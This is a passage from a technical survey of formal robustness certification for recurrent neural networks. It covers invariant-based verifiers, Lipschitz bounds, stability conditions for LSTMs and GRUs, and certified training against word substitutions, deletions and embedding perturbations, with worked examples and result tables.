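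Their toy network has one hidden unit, whose value is also the output:

$$v^{(t)}=\max\!\left(m^{(t)}+x^{(t)},\,0\right),\qquad m^{(1)}=0,\qquad m^{(t+1)}=v^{(t)}.$$

Every input lies in $[-3,3]$, and the claim is that the output never reaches 16 within five steps. The proposed invariant is $m\le3(t-1)$, and the proof has three parts.

1. At the first step the memory is 0 and so is the bound.
2. If $m\le3(t-1)$ at some step, then $v\le3(t-1)+3=3t$, which is exactly the bound for the memory at the next step.
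3. Within five steps the memory is at most 12, so the output is at most 15.

RnnVerify checks the second and third parts with Marabou, a solver for feed-forward ReLU networks, which searches for counterexamples. For the second part, it looks for values of $x$, $m$ and $t$ that satisfy the invariant but give $v>3t$. For the third, it looks for values that give $v\ge16$. If Marabou shows that neither counterexample exists, the claim holds for every permitted sequence. If it finds one for the third part, the claim may still be true, because the counterexample may use a memory value that the real network never reaches.

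### Searching for the invariant

With a single memory unit, RnnVerify tries bounds of the form $m\le\alpha(t-1)$ and finds $\alpha$ by binary search. It raises $\alpha$ if the bound is too tight for the induction step to succeed, and lowers $\alpha$ if the induction step succeeds but the bound is too loose to prove the claim. In the toy network, induction requires $\alpha\ge3$ and the claim requires $4\alpha+3<16$, so any value with $3\le\alpha<3.25$ works. A search that starts between −16 and 16 tries 0, 8, 4 and 2 before reaching 3.

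Several memory units in one layer make this harder, because each bound depends on the others. Take two units with

$$v_1=\max(m_1+m_2-x,\,0),\qquad v_2=\max(-m_1+m_2+x,\,0),$$

the same input range and three time steps. The second unit needs a slope of 3. With that slope, the bound $m_1\le8(t-1)$ fails at step 3, where the first sum can reach $16+6+3=25$ but the bound allows only 24. A slope of 9 works. For $T$ steps the first slope has to be $3T$, so an invariant that holds for a short sequence may fail for a longer one. (Jacoby and colleagues illustrate the conflict with a slope of 2 for the second unit, but their numbers don't show it: the first bound then still holds at all three steps, and the second one fails.)

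For such layers, RnnVerify uses a mixed-integer solver to choose all the slopes at once. The solver either finds valid linear bounds, minimizing their total width, or proves that none exist. Its program includes the induction condition for every time step, so it grows with the sequence, but it covers one layer at a time and doesn't chain the steps together. In the experiments, this was never the slowest part, and checking invariants with the feed-forward solver took 85% of the running time.

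### Speaker recognition

Jacoby and colleagues tested RnnVerify on six ReLU networks that distinguish 20 speakers. Each network has about 220 neurons, but most are in five layers without memory, and the recurrent layers have only two, four or eight units. Each of the 25 test inputs repeated one randomly selected frame of 40 numbers at every time step. The attacker could change every number by up to 0.01 at every step.

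On a smaller network trained for a comparison with RNSVerify, RnnVerify solved a query with 180 time steps in 2.5 seconds. RNSVerify, which unrolls the network, had not finished after 24 hours.

On the six larger networks, RnnVerify proved 1,919 of 2,850 queries, or 67%, for lengths from 2 to 20 steps. The median time was 5.4 seconds and the longest 95 minutes. The table shows how many of the 25 inputs it certified at four of these lengths.

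| Memory units in the recurrent layers | 2 steps | 5 steps | 10 steps | 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| 2 and 2 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| 4 | 25 | 25 | 14 | 12 |
| 4 and 2 | 25 | 19 | 16 | 15 |
| 4 and 4 | 25 | 25 | 8 | 8 |
| 8 | 25 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The proof rate is 67% overall but falls steeply as the networks get larger. About half of the proofs come from the two networks with two memory units per layer, while the network with eight units has proofs for only 64 of its 475 queries. The LSTMs in the earlier experiments each have at least 32 units. Each query also covers only the class with the second-highest score, so a proof doesn't rule out a switch to one of the other 18 speakers.

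Jacoby and colleagues attribute the decline with length to the shape of the invariants. A linear bound keeps rising with $t$, while the neurons' actual values usually don't grow much. The bounds also lose precision because they treat each unit separately. In the earlier two-unit ReLU network, $p$ becomes $\max(p-q+x,\,0)$ and $q$ becomes $x+1$ at every step, for inputs in $[-1,1]$. The true maximum of the pre-activation of $p$ at step 5 is 1, but separate linear bounds on $p$ and $q$ allow it to reach 5, which is no better than interval arithmetic.

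The relation $p\le q$, which gives the true maximum at any length, is an inductive invariant. It holds at the start, where both are zero. If it holds at one step, then the next $p$ is at most $\max(x,0)$, and the next $q$ is $x+1$, which is never smaller. RnnVerify's linear templates can't express a relation between two units, but its method of checking invariants would work for such a relation.

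### Invariants for gated cells

Jacoby and colleagues left LSTMs and GRUs to future work. In *LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents* (2025), Hosseini, Lomuscio and Paoletti extended the use of invariants to agents that act on an environment and to claims without a time limit, such as that an agent never leaves a safe region. They prove that no algorithm can decide every claim of this kind. Their method requires piecewise-linear constraints, and their experiments use plain recurrent networks. They say the formulation also accommodates LSTMs, but a sound proof would then have to account for the error from approximating the gates with piecewise-linear functions.

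Control engineers have derived invariants for gated cells by hand. One example, from the earlier description of the GRU, is the interval from −1 to 1. Bonassi, Farina and Scattolini (2020), in *On the stability properties of Gated Recurrent Units neural networks*, add that a state that starts outside this interval enters it after finitely many steps.

An LSTM's cell state has no such fixed limit, but if the inputs are bounded, the forget gate can't come arbitrarily close to 1. Let $\bar f$ and $\bar\imath$ be the largest values that the forget and input gates can take, and $\bar g$ the largest size of the new content. Then

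$$|c|\le\bar c=\frac{\bar\imath\,\bar g}{1-\bar f}$$

is an invariant, because $\bar f\,\bar c+\bar\imath\,\bar g=\bar c$.

*Enhancing AI System Resiliency* (Yoshihara, Yamamoto and colleagues, 2025) tightens the limit on the cell state by repeating the calculation. The first calculation assumes that the hidden state can be as large as 1. The resulting limit on the cell state, together with the output gate's range, gives a smaller limit on the hidden state, which narrows the gates' ranges for the next calculation. In a cell with one unit, inputs in $[-1,1]$, input weights of 0.5, recurrent weights of 1 and no biases, the limit on the cell state falls from 4.06 to 3.23 after one repetition and settles near 3.08.

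This bound covers every input in $[-1,1]$, so it is not specific to any one sequence. A verifier based on back-substitution could still use it to cap the cell state's range, which would keep the rectangles for the forget product from growing indefinitely.

### From a Lipschitz constant to a certified radius

A function $f$ has the Lipschitz constant $L$ if

$$\|f(v)-f(v')\|_2\le L\,\|v-v'\|_2$$

for every pair of inputs. Suppose $f$ computes the class scores. A change of size $r$ then moves the vector of scores by at most $Lr$, and the difference between any two scores by at most $\sqrt2\,Lr$. If the predicted class leads every rival by at least $m$, no change smaller than $m/(\sqrt2\,L)$ alters the answer. With a margin of 1.2 and $L=4$, the certified radius is 0.21. If $L$ bounds the margin itself instead of the scores, the factor $\sqrt2$ disappears.

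This radius is a certificate because $L$ is a proven bound, whereas CLEVER-RNN's score relies on sampled gradients. Once $L$ has been computed for a network, certifying another input takes one run of the network and one division. However, $L$ has to cover the most sensitive point anywhere in the input space. At an input where most tanh units are on the flat parts of their curves, the network may react far less than $L$ allows, making the certified radius much too small.

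The radius here measures the whole sequence in the $\ell_2$ norm, so the radius per frame is smaller by a factor of $\sqrt T$.

Finding the exact Lipschitz constant is NP-hard even for feed-forward networks, as Revay, Wang and Manchester note in *Recurrent Equilibrium Networks* (2021). The simplest upper bound is the product of the weight matrices' norms, but it can be very loose.

### RNN-SDP

Hamelbeck and Schiffer (2025), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification for Recurrent Neural Networks via Convex Relaxation*, compute a tighter Lipschitz bound for vanilla recurrent networks. Their method, RNN-SDP, adapts LipSDP, which bounds the Lipschitz constant of feed-forward networks. RNN-SDP still unrolls the network to a fixed length $N$, but it analyzes all the time steps together instead of multiplying their separate worst cases.

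The method compares two runs of the network. Write $\Delta$ for the difference between them, $v_k$ for the pre-activation of unit $k$ and $a_k$ for its output, counting a unit at two time steps as two units. The slope of tanh lies between 0 and 1, so $\Delta a_k$ has the same sign as $\Delta v_k$ and is no larger. Both facts fit into one inequality:

$$\Delta a_k\,(\Delta v_k-\Delta a_k)\ge0.$$

RNN-SDP looks for the smallest $\rho$, and a weight $\lambda_k\ge0$ for each unit, such that

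$$\|\Delta F\|^2-\rho\left(\|\Delta x\|^2+\|\Delta a^{(0)}\|^2\right)+2\sum_k\lambda_k\,\Delta a_k(\Delta v_k-\Delta a_k)\ \le\ 0$$

for all values of the differences. Here $F$ is the output after the last step, $x$ the whole input sequence and $a^{(0)}$ the initial state. In a real network the sum is never negative, so the first two terms can't be positive, and $L=\sqrt\rho$ is a valid constant.

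Every $\Delta v_k$ is a linear function of the other differences. The condition therefore requires that a matrix with entries linear in $\rho$ and the $\lambda_k$ have no positive eigenvalue. Minimising $\rho$ under this condition is a semidefinite program, which is convex, so solvers find the global optimum.

For the one-unit function $2\tanh(3x)$, the condition becomes $\rho\ge9\lambda^2/(2\lambda-4)$. The right-hand side is smallest at $\lambda=4$, which gives $\rho=36$ and $L=6$, the function's steepest slope. With more units the result is usually not exact, because each unit has its own inequality. For example, the function $\tanh(x)-\tanh(x)$ is always zero, but the program allows the two units' outputs to change by different amounts for the same change in input, so it returns $L=1$, compared with 2 from multiplying matrix norms.

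### The tank experiment and errors in the initial state

Hamelbeck and Schiffer trained 100 networks to predict the water levels in three connected tanks from the inflows. To check the bounds, they used gradient ascent to search for pairs of runs with the largest ratio of output difference to input difference. The largest ratio found is a lower bound on the true constant.

For a single time step, RNN-SDP's average bound was less than 1% above this lower bound. The gap grew with sequence length and levelled off at about 30%, so on average the method overestimates the constant by no more than that. Estimates from ten million random pairs were much lower on long sequences, which could make a network look less sensitive than it is. Using the known range of the inputs to limit the slopes of tanh reduced the bounds by only 1.1% on average.

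The 30% gap can't be compared directly with the factors of 13 to 35 between attacks and POPQORN's radii. RNN-SDP comes close to the network's greatest sensitivity over all inputs, whereas a certificate for a classifier depends on the sensitivity near one input. The tank networks also have no classes, since they predict levels.

The constant fell over roughly the first ten steps and then stayed nearly level, even though a longer sequence gives an attacker more inputs to change. It fell because RNN-SDP also lets the initial state differ between the two runs, and in a short sequence an error in that state reaches the output before its effect has faded. Such errors matter in control systems that often restart the network from an estimated state. A classifier that always starts from zero has no such error, and leaving $\Delta a^{(0)}$ out of the program could only lower its constant.

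Whether the constant levels off also depends on training. Hamelbeck and Schiffer penalised recurrent weight matrices with a spectral norm above 1, and note that without stability the constant can grow without limit as the sequence gets longer. The program grows with sequence length even when the constant levels off. For a vanilla RNN with 32 units that reads an image in 14 frames of 56 pixels, the program's matrix would have 1,264 rows.

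### One inequality for every length

Induction can remove the dependence on $N$. *Contraction-Based Methods for Stable Identification and Robust Machine Learning* (2021) describes a condition on a single time step that bounds the sensitivity over any number of them. It measures the distance between the hidden states of two runs by $V=\Delta a^\top P\,\Delta a$, where $P$ is a positive definite matrix, and requires

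$$V^{(t)}-V^{(t-1)}\ \le\ \gamma^2\|\Delta x^{(t)}\|^2-\|\Delta F^{(t)}\|^2.$$

When one adds up these inequalities from the first step to the last, the intermediate values of $V$ cancel. If both runs start from the same state, $V$ is zero at the beginning, and it can't be negative at the end, so

$$\sum_{t=1}^T\|\Delta F^{(t)}\|^2\ \le\ \gamma^2\sum_{t=1}^T\|\Delta x^{(t)}\|^2$$

for every $T$. The final scores are part of the sum on the left, so $\gamma$ can take the place of $L$ in the certified radius.

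The condition uses the same kind of inequality for the activation functions as RNN-SDP, but its matrices don't grow with the sequence length. *A Convex Parameterization of Robust Recurrent Neural Networks* (Revay, Wang and Manchester, 2020) builds this condition into training, so every network it produces comes with a value of $\gamma$. According to *Lur'e-Postnikov Stability Analysis of Closed-Loop Control Systems* (2025), stability analysis with quadratic constraints of this type has covered only vanilla RNNs, while the conditions for GRUs and LSTMs rely on worst-case norms and are conservative.

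### Contracting LSTMs and GRUs

Those conditions ensure that the influence of earlier hidden states fades. Miller and Hardt (2018, *Stable Recurrent Models*) call a recurrent network stable if there is a $\lambda<1$ such that applying the same input to any two hidden states shrinks the distance between them to at most $\lambda$ times its previous value. A vanilla tanh network is stable if the spectral norm of $W^{aa}$ is below 1.

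A certificate for any length follows directly. If each frame changes by at most $\varepsilon$ and one step turns this into a change of at most $\kappa\varepsilon$ in the hidden state, the total after any number of steps is at most

$$\kappa\varepsilon\,(1+\lambda+\lambda^2+\dots)=\frac{\kappa\varepsilon}{1-\lambda}.$$

Let $w$ be the difference between two rows of the output matrix. The answer can't change as long as $\varepsilon<m(1-\lambda)/(\kappa\|w\|)$. With $m=2$, $\kappa=1$ and $\|w\|=2$, the radius per frame is 0.1 for $\lambda=0.9$ and 0.01 for $\lambda=0.99$, regardless of the sequence's length.

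Gated cells need much stricter limits on their weights. Miller and Hardt's condition for an LSTM depends on the largest value the forget gate can take. If that value is 0.9, the absolute values of the recurrent weights into each unit must add up to less than 0.1 for the input and output gates, at most 0.025 for the cell gate, and less than 0.01 for the forget gate.

In a GRU, a difference between two old states can reach the new state in three ways: directly through the update gate $z$, through the proposed state $n$, and by changing $z$ itself. Bonassi and colleagues' condition keeps the sum of these effects below the original difference. In the notation used earlier, it reads

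$$\|W^{na}\|_\infty\left(\tfrac14\|W^{ra}\|_\infty+\bar r\right)\ <\ 1-\frac{1+\bar n}{4(1-\bar z)}\,\|W^{za}\|_\infty,$$

where bars mark the largest possible values, $\|\cdot\|_\infty$ is the largest absolute row sum, and the reset gate acts before the matrix multiplication. An update gate near 1 lets a GRU hold on to its state, but it also makes the fraction on the right very large. With $\bar n=0.9$, the row sums of $W^{za}$ must stay below 0.21 if $\bar z=0.9$, and below 0.021 if $\bar z=0.99$.

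Yoshihara and colleagues relax a similar condition for LSTMs, which requires a certain number to be below 1, by using their tightened bounds on the cell state. Over 20 randomly initialised networks, this lowered the number by 32% on average, and all 20 then met the condition. In the one-unit cell above, however, the number falls only from 2.67 to 2.33, so the cell still fails the condition.

A robustness certificate needs incremental input-to-state stability, which bounds the distance between two runs of the network. *Deep Long-Short Term Memory networks* (2023) deals with this property for stacked LSTM layers. *LSTM Neural Networks* (2019) and *Infinity-norm-based Input-to-State-Stable Long Short-Term Memory networks* (2025) give conditions for ordinary input-to-state stability, which keeps the state bounded when the inputs are bounded but doesn't help with robustness.

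### The price of forgetting

A network with $\lambda=0.9$ shrinks a difference made 100 steps ago to less than 0.003% of its original size. Miller and Hardt show that a stable network's state therefore depends almost entirely on recent inputs. If each frame can move the state by at most 1, the last 66 frames determine the $\lambda=0.9$ network's state to within 0.01. A verifier could unroll only those 66 steps and allow for the remaining error. But the network can't solve a task whose answer depends on a much earlier input.

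To measure how much the stability constraint reduces performance, Miller and Hardt trained networks with and without it. Lower numbers are better in every row except slot-filling, in which the network labels the words of a travel request.

| Task and measure | Vanilla, free | Vanilla, stable | LSTM, free | LSTM, stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Music, negative log-likelihood | 8.9 | 8.9 | 8.5 | 8.5 |
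| Slot-filling, F1 score | 94.7 | 94.7 | 95.1 | 94.6 |
| Predicting words, perplexity | 146.7 | 143.5 | 95.7 | 113.2 |
| Predicting characters, bits per character | 1.8 | 1.9 | 1.4 | 1.9 |

Enforcing stability barely reduces the vanilla networks' performance. On language tasks, it removes part of the LSTM's advantage in word prediction and all of it in character prediction. Tuning may explain part of this loss, since Miller and Hardt chose the training settings for the unconstrained networks and reused them for the stable ones.

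Requiring stability reduces accuracy only slightly when the task doesn't need a long memory. Bonassi and colleagues trained a GRU with three stacked layers of seven units to predict the water levels in a system of four tanks, where the effect of past states fades over time. The network trained with the stability constraint reached an average fit of 97.05%, compared with 97.21% without it, but needed 640 passes through the training data instead of 383. The stability condition requires the difference between its two sides to be negative, and for the unconstrained network the difference was more than 3,000. Because the condition is sufficient but not necessary, this doesn't prove that the unconstrained network is unstable.

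Yoshihara and colleagues make the trade-off adjustable. They define an LSTM's recovery time as the number of steps its output takes to return to within a chosen tolerance of normal after a disturbance ends, and they derive an upper bound on it from the weights alone. On a two-tank system, a stronger penalty during training shortened the recovery time but increased the prediction error. They expect the accuracy loss to grow and the bound to become looser on tasks that depend on long-term memory.

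## Word changes in text and training for certifiability

Someone who wants to get an abusive comment past a filter edits its words. Most of the certificates described so far instead cover small shifts in a word's embedding, the list of numbers that represents it. A ball around that embedding covers a synonym only if it is wide enough to include the synonym's embedding, and a ball that wide also contains many points that don't correspond to any word.

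Suppose embeddings have a single coordinate, with "movie" at 0.10 and "film" at 0.15. The smallest ball centered on "movie" that includes "film" runs from 0.05 to 0.15, so half of it extends away from the synonym. Real embeddings have dozens or hundreds of coordinates, and an $\ell_\infty$ ball must extend in both directions along every coordinate by the largest difference between the two words in any coordinate.

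### Substitutions, deletions and insertions

*A Survey of Adversarial Defences and Robustness in NLP* (Goyal, Doddapaneni and colleagues, 2022) describes attacks on characters, words and whole sentences. Some are very simple. In one, adding full stops and spaces between words lowered the toxicity scores from Google's Perspective service.

A substitution set lists, for each position $i$ of a sentence $x$, the words $S(x,i)$ that may appear there, including the original. The attacker picks one word from each list, so the number of words stays the same. A deletion set contains every sentence that results from removing up to $k$ permitted words, and an insertion set contains every sentence that results from adding up to $k$. The Levenshtein distance between two strings is the smallest number of replacements, deletions and insertions, usually of single characters, that turns one into the other.

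These sets are finite, but combinations of substitutions often make them too large for a verifier to run the network on every member. In *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019) count a median of $10^{31}$ variants per review in IMDB, a dataset of film reviews.

They allow up to eight substitutes per word, taken from its nearest neighbours in a set of embeddings that places antonyms far apart. A language model then removes substitutes that fit the sentence badly. Some poor substitutes remain. In one attack on a negative review, "worst" became "toughest" and "actors" became "protagonists". A certificate covers every substitute on the list, including poor ones like these, but not good synonyms that the list omits.

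Giving all interchangeable words the same embedding, which would seem to make certification unnecessary, would also give words with opposite meanings the same embedding. Each word's substitutes have substitutes of their own, and following these links puts 19,122 of the 50,000 words in one group, which includes both "excellent" and "terrible".

### One box for all substitutions

Interval bounds can cover every combination of substitutes in one pass. For each position, Jia and colleagues draw the smallest box that contains the embeddings $\phi(w)$ of all permitted words. In coordinate $j$, its ends are

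$$\ell_{ij}=\min_{w\in S(x,i)}\phi(w)_j,\qquad u_{ij}=\max_{w\in S(x,i)}\phi(w)_j.$$

In the example above, the box runs from 0.10 to 0.15. The verifier passes these intervals through the LSTM. Affine maps and activation functions follow the usual rules, and the minimum and maximum of a gate product always lie at corners of the rectangle formed by its two input intervals.

A box fits poorly around the embeddings of a word's substitutes if they lie along a diagonal, because most of the box is then empty. Jia and colleagues therefore add a trainable layer that transforms each word's embedding before the verifier draws the box. Without this layer, or when the box was drawn before the layer was applied, they couldn't train a convolutional network to a certified accuracy above 52.2%.

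Separate boxes can't express a limit on the total number of changes. If an attacker may replace any one character in a text with any other, the change could be at any position, so every box has to contain the whole alphabet. Together, the boxes then include every text of the same length.

### Training on the worst case

Interval bounds certify almost nothing on an ordinarily trained network. Jia and colleagues make the bound part of the training objective. For an example $z$ and weights $\theta$, let $f(z,\theta)$ be the ordinary loss and $u(z,\theta)$ the upper bound on the loss over all substitutions. Training minimises

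$$\sum_z\bigl[(1-\kappa)\,f(z,\theta)+\kappa\,u(z,\theta)\bigr],$$

where $\kappa$ sets the weight of the worst case. It rises from 0 to 0.8 for the IMDB networks, while the boxes grow from single points to full size. The bound consists of ordinary differentiable operations, so gradient descent can adjust the weights to keep the intervals narrow. Each pass through the data takes two to four times as long as in ordinary training.

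Jia and colleagues tested three types of network on 1,000 reviews. Each range in the table contains the true robust accuracy. The lower number is the percentage of all reviews that the network classifies correctly and the interval bounds certify. The upper number is the percentage that the network still classifies correctly after a genetic algorithm has searched for harmful substitutions.

| Network | Ordinary training | Training with added random variants | Training on the interval bound |
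|---|---|---|---|
| Average of word embeddings | 0.8–9.6% | 3.5–34.6% | 68.9–70.5% |
| Convolutional | 0.1–7.9% | 0.3–35.2% | 74.2–75.0% |
| Bidirectional LSTM | 0.0–6.9% | 0.0–33.0% | 63.0–64.7% |

After certified training, the LSTM has the lowest certified accuracy, but loose bounds explain little of the difference. Its range is only 1.7 points wide, about the same as for averaged embeddings, a network without recurrence. The attack also succeeds more often against the LSTM, so the network itself is less robust. On SNLI, a dataset for testing whether one sentence follows from another, two networks without recurrence reached certified accuracies of 72.7% and 72.4%.

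Certified training also reduces accuracy on unchanged text. The convolutional network's accuracy fell from 89% to 81%, and it reached only 86% on its training data. Making the network larger didn't help. Requiring narrow intervals seems to rule out many functions that an ordinary network could learn.

### Can intervals survive a long computation?

Jia and colleagues expected recurrent networks to be hard to certify, because errors can grow along a long chain of operations. They tested this with an artificial task in which an LSTM reads a sequence of words and decides whether the first and last are the same. The attacker may replace every word in between with any word in the vocabulary. To answer correctly, the network has to keep the first word intact in memory until the end.

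The network had 300 hidden units and was trained on 4,000 random sequences of 3 to 10 words. Training started with 50 passes on the ordinary loss alone, because otherwise it got stuck in poor solutions. The interval bounds then certified the right answer on all 1,000 test sequences.

The gates can explain how this is possible, although Jia and colleagues don't report their values. Suppose one entry of the cell state equals 1 after the first word, and eight arbitrary words follow. If the forget gate lies in $[0.9,1]$ and the input gate in $[0,0.1]$, interval arithmetic bounds the entry's final value between −0.14 and 1.80. If the gates instead lie in $[0.999,1]$ and $[0,0.001]$, the bounds are 0.984 and 1.008. The second interval is much narrower because an input gate near 0 adds very little slack at each word, even though a forget gate near 1 preserves the slack already there.

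Intervals can therefore certify a recurrent computation if training gives the network suitable weights. The evidence for long sequences is more limited. The memory task has at most ten time steps in training. IMDB reviews can have hundreds of words, but the IMDB classifier averages the hidden states from all time steps, so a word can affect the answer even if the network doesn't retain it for long. Neither experiment tests whether intervals remain narrow when a network has to retain information for hundreds of steps.

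Other evidence suggests that length remains a problem. *STR-Cert* (2024) covers networks that read text in images. As perturbations grew, the share of inputs certified fell faster for LSTM decoders than for a Transformer that predicts all characters in parallel, and the paper attributes this to precision lost at each recurrent step.

### Deletions and the shift they cause

If an attacker deletes "the" from "to the movie", the second time step receives "movie" and the third receives nothing. Every later word moves one position earlier. A verifier with one box per time step would need boxes that contain both $x_t$ and $x_{t+1}$, which are usually unrelated words. With up to $k$ deletions, each box would have to cover $k+1$ successive words, and the number of time steps would also vary.

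ARC, a verifier that Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni (2021), in *Certified Robustness to Programmable Transformations in LSTMs*, built for this problem, keeps track of positions in the original sentence instead of time steps. Let $H_{k,j}$ be the set of states the LSTM can reach after dealing with the first $j$ original words and deleting exactly $k$ of them. If $x_j$ is a word that the attacker may delete, then

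$$H_{k,j}=\{\mathrm{LSTM}(x_j,h):h\in H_{k,j-1}\}\ \cup\ H_{k-1,j-1}.$$

The first part reads $x_j$, and the second skips it and leaves the state unchanged. Every state in $H_{k,j}$ has the same original word next, so the sentences stay aligned even though words are missing. Substitutions and duplications add similar terms with their own counters, which also enforce the limit on the number of changes.

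Sentences that begin with the same words share their states, so ARC computes each shared state only once. The sets of states could still grow exponentially, so ARC replaces each set with the smallest box that contains it. This keeps the result sound but can make it loose. For example, merging $[1,2]$ with $[10,12]$ gives $[1,12]$, which includes many values that no sentence produces.

If an attacker may delete either "to" or "the" and may replace "movie" with "film" or "movies", then "to the movie" has nine possible versions, including the original. Running the LSTM on each version separately takes 21 applications of the cell. Sharing common beginnings reduces this to 12, and merging reduces it to 7. For a fixed limit on the number of changes, ARC's work grows linearly with sentence length.

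The rules for describing such edits come from an earlier paper by the same three researchers, *Robustness to Programmable String Transformations via Augmented Abstract Training* (2020). Each rule specifies which words it matches and what may replace them.

### What ARC certifies

ARC can also supply the worst-case loss for training. Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni trained LSTMs on SST2, a dataset of film-review sentences with two labels, and allowed up to two changes of each listed type. They also tested every permitted variant of each sentence, which gives the true robust accuracy. All numbers are percentages of the test set.

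| Permitted changes | Ordinary training: accuracy | certified | truly robust | ARC training: accuracy | certified | truly robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete stop words, substitute synonyms | 84.6 | 4.6 | 68.9 | 82.5 | 72.5 | 77.0 |
| Duplicate words, substitute synonyms | 84.6 | 0.5 | 55.1 | 80.2 | 55.4 | 64.0 |
| Delete stop words, duplicate words | 84.6 | 1.2 | 65.2 | 82.6 | 69.4 | 74.6 |

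The true values help separate loose bounds from real weaknesses, which attacks alone can't do. In the first row, the ordinary LSTM is robust on 68.9% of the sentences but ARC certifies only 4.6%, so loose bounds account for a gap of 64 points. After ARC training, the gap is 4.5 points. Training also made the network itself more robust but lowered its accuracy by about two points. Adversarial training with an attack called HotFlip raised true robustness to 74.6% in the same setting, but ARC could certify only 4.3%.

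The bounds loosen as the number of changes grows. For the network trained on two duplications and two substitutions, the gap between true and certified robustness is 3.6 percentage points for one change of each type, 8.6 for two and 12.4 for three. With five of each, a sentence can have up to about $10^{10}$ variants, too many to test, but ARC still certifies 41.7% of the test set. Certifying the whole test set took 3.6 minutes on average. The gap is also wider for Tree-LSTMs, which combine words along a sentence's grammatical structure. With duplications and substitutions, 37.6% of sentences were truly robust and ARC certified 17.1%.

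On IMDB, Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni compared ARC with Jia and colleagues' training method for a bidirectional LSTM. With one substitution allowed, ARC's network had 87.7% accuracy and 77.8% certified accuracy, compared with 76.8% and 67.0% for Jia and colleagues' network. With two allowed, certified accuracy was 71.0% for ARC and 64.8% for Jia and colleagues' method. But Jia and colleagues' method trains the network to withstand substitutions at every position at once, which is much harder. The comparison therefore mainly shows how much accuracy a network can keep when its designers assume that the attacker changes only one or two words.

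They also ran POPQORN on the first 100 SST2 sentences, allowing up to three word substitutions. POPQORN works on norm balls, so they gave each word an $\ell_1$ ball with a radius equal to the distance to its farthest synonym.

| | ARC | POPQORN |
|---|---|---|
| Certified, ordinarily trained LSTM | 5% | 28% |
| Certified, ARC-trained LSTM | 67% | 22% |
| Time per sentence | 0.17 seconds | 12.7 minutes |

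Despite the larger input regions, POPQORN's planes certify more than five times as many sentences as ARC's intervals on the ordinary LSTM. ARC certifies more on the network trained to suit intervals, although POPQORN crashed on 45 of the 100 sentences there. ARC is therefore a poor choice for checking an LSTM that someone else trained without certification in mind, but a good one for anyone who can retrain the network.

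ARC's rules can describe almost any local edit, but the experiments test only substitutions, duplications and deletions of common words such as "the". Certifying robustness to the insertion of an arbitrary word would require a box around the whole vocabulary, and interval analysis could succeed only if the network had learned to ignore the inserted word. The experiments also don't test attacks that add a distracting sentence.

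### Counting edits with a Lipschitz constant

*Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* (Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher, 2025) presents LipsLev, a method that certifies robustness to single-character edits without using intervals. LipsLev computes a constant $G$ such that one edit changes the margin by at most $G$. If the margin over every other class is more than $kG$, no $k$ edits can change the network's answer, wherever they occur. On AG-News, a dataset of news articles, LipsLev certified 38.80% of the texts for one edit and 13.93% for two. Each certificate takes one run of the network.

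LipsLev covers only convolutional networks. ARC uses intervals and certifies deletions and duplications, because it computes separate intervals for each number of changes. Abad Rocamora and colleagues nevertheless include it among the earlier verifiers that they say are restricted to replacements by the fixed input length of interval methods.

The contraction condition for stable recurrent networks could provide a similar certificate. After an insertion or deletion, the original and edited texts continue with the same words, so the effect of the edit on the hidden state fades. The effect would fade much less if the edit were near the end of the text.

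### RNN-Guard and changes to every frame

In *RNN-Guard*, Zhang, Du and colleagues (2023) return to balls around embeddings, allowing every word's embedding to move by up to $\varepsilon$ in each coordinate at the same time. They describe the extension to word substitutions as an open problem, but one possible approach is to use Jia and colleagues' boxes as input to RNN-Guard, since a box is a simple zonotope.

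The RNN-Guard paper presents its method as the first certified defence against attacks on several frames, and says that POPQORN and Cert-RNN consider changes to only one. This is wrong for POPQORN, since Ko and colleagues let every frame change in their main experiments. Jia and colleagues had also certified robustness to simultaneous changes to every word four years before RNN-Guard.

RNN-Guard introduces InterZono, a domain that intersects a zonotope with a second, simpler one. The main zonotope is the same as in Cert-RNN and tracks how neurons depend on shared inputs. After each nonlinear operation, the second is a box that contains the function's exact range. When the verifier needs bounds on a neuron, it computes them from both zonotopes and keeps the tighter lower and upper bounds. This excludes values that Cert-RNN's lines for tanh allow but that fall outside the true range.

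This helps LSTMs much more than GRUs. On Rotten Tomatoes film reviews, InterZono raised the certified share from 6.8% to 14.8% for an LSTM with 32 units, but only from 17.4% to 17.8% for a GRU. On the larger Yelp dataset, InterZono took 12% to 21% longer than an ordinary zonotope.

Zhang, Du and colleagues then trained networks on a mixture of the ordinary loss and the worst-case loss that InterZono allows. The table shows their results for networks with 32 units. After ordinary training, RNN-Guard certified less than 1% of the reviews for each of these networks. Adversarial training raised the share to as much as 49.8% for the vanilla RNN and 29.6% for the LSTM on Yelp, but to no more than 1% for the other three.

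| Network and reviews | Clean accuracy, ordinary training | Clean accuracy, RNN-Guard | Certified at $\varepsilon=0.03$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vanilla RNN, Rotten Tomatoes | 75.0% | 67.6% | 65.3% |
| LSTM, Rotten Tomatoes | 75.2% | 73.9% | 65.3% |
| GRU, Rotten Tomatoes | 75.5% | 73.7% | 64.6% |
| LSTM, Yelp | 79.8% | 72.4% | 66.4% |
| GRU, Yelp | 79.1% | 71.3% | 66.9% |

Clean accuracy falls by between about one point and almost eight. Training is also slow. One pass through the Rotten Tomatoes data took 3,487 seconds for the LSTM, about 370 times as long as ordinary training. Zhang, Du and colleagues didn't compare their method with training on plain intervals, so their results don't show whether the tighter domain justifies the extra time.

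They did include a training method they built from POPQORN's bounds, but its certified share was only 0.97% for the LSTM on Rotten Tomatoes. They attribute this to the method's focus on changes to single frames. If so, the low share comes from how they set up the training, since POPQORN's bounds could have covered all frames.

More seriously, RNN-Guard's certified shares conflict with the results of the paper's own attacks. If the certificates are sound, the certified share can't exceed the share of inputs that survive an attack of the same size. Yet for the vanilla network on Rotten Tomatoes, the certified share is 65.3%, while only 61.4% of inputs survive an adaptive attack at the same radius. On a dataset of toxic comments, the numbers are 76.4% and 36.6%. Zhang, Du and colleagues state that the settings were otherwise the same. Either the attack was stronger than they report, the tables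 contain errors, or some of the certificates are false. An independent check of the code would have to establish which before anyone relies on these certified shares.

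## Guarantees from random sampling

The certificates described so far depend on rules for the operations inside a network, so a mistake in the rule for a gate product can make a certificate false. Sampling methods only run the network and count its predictions. They work the same way for an LSTM, a convolutional network or a Transformer, and their bounds don't become looser from one time step to the next.

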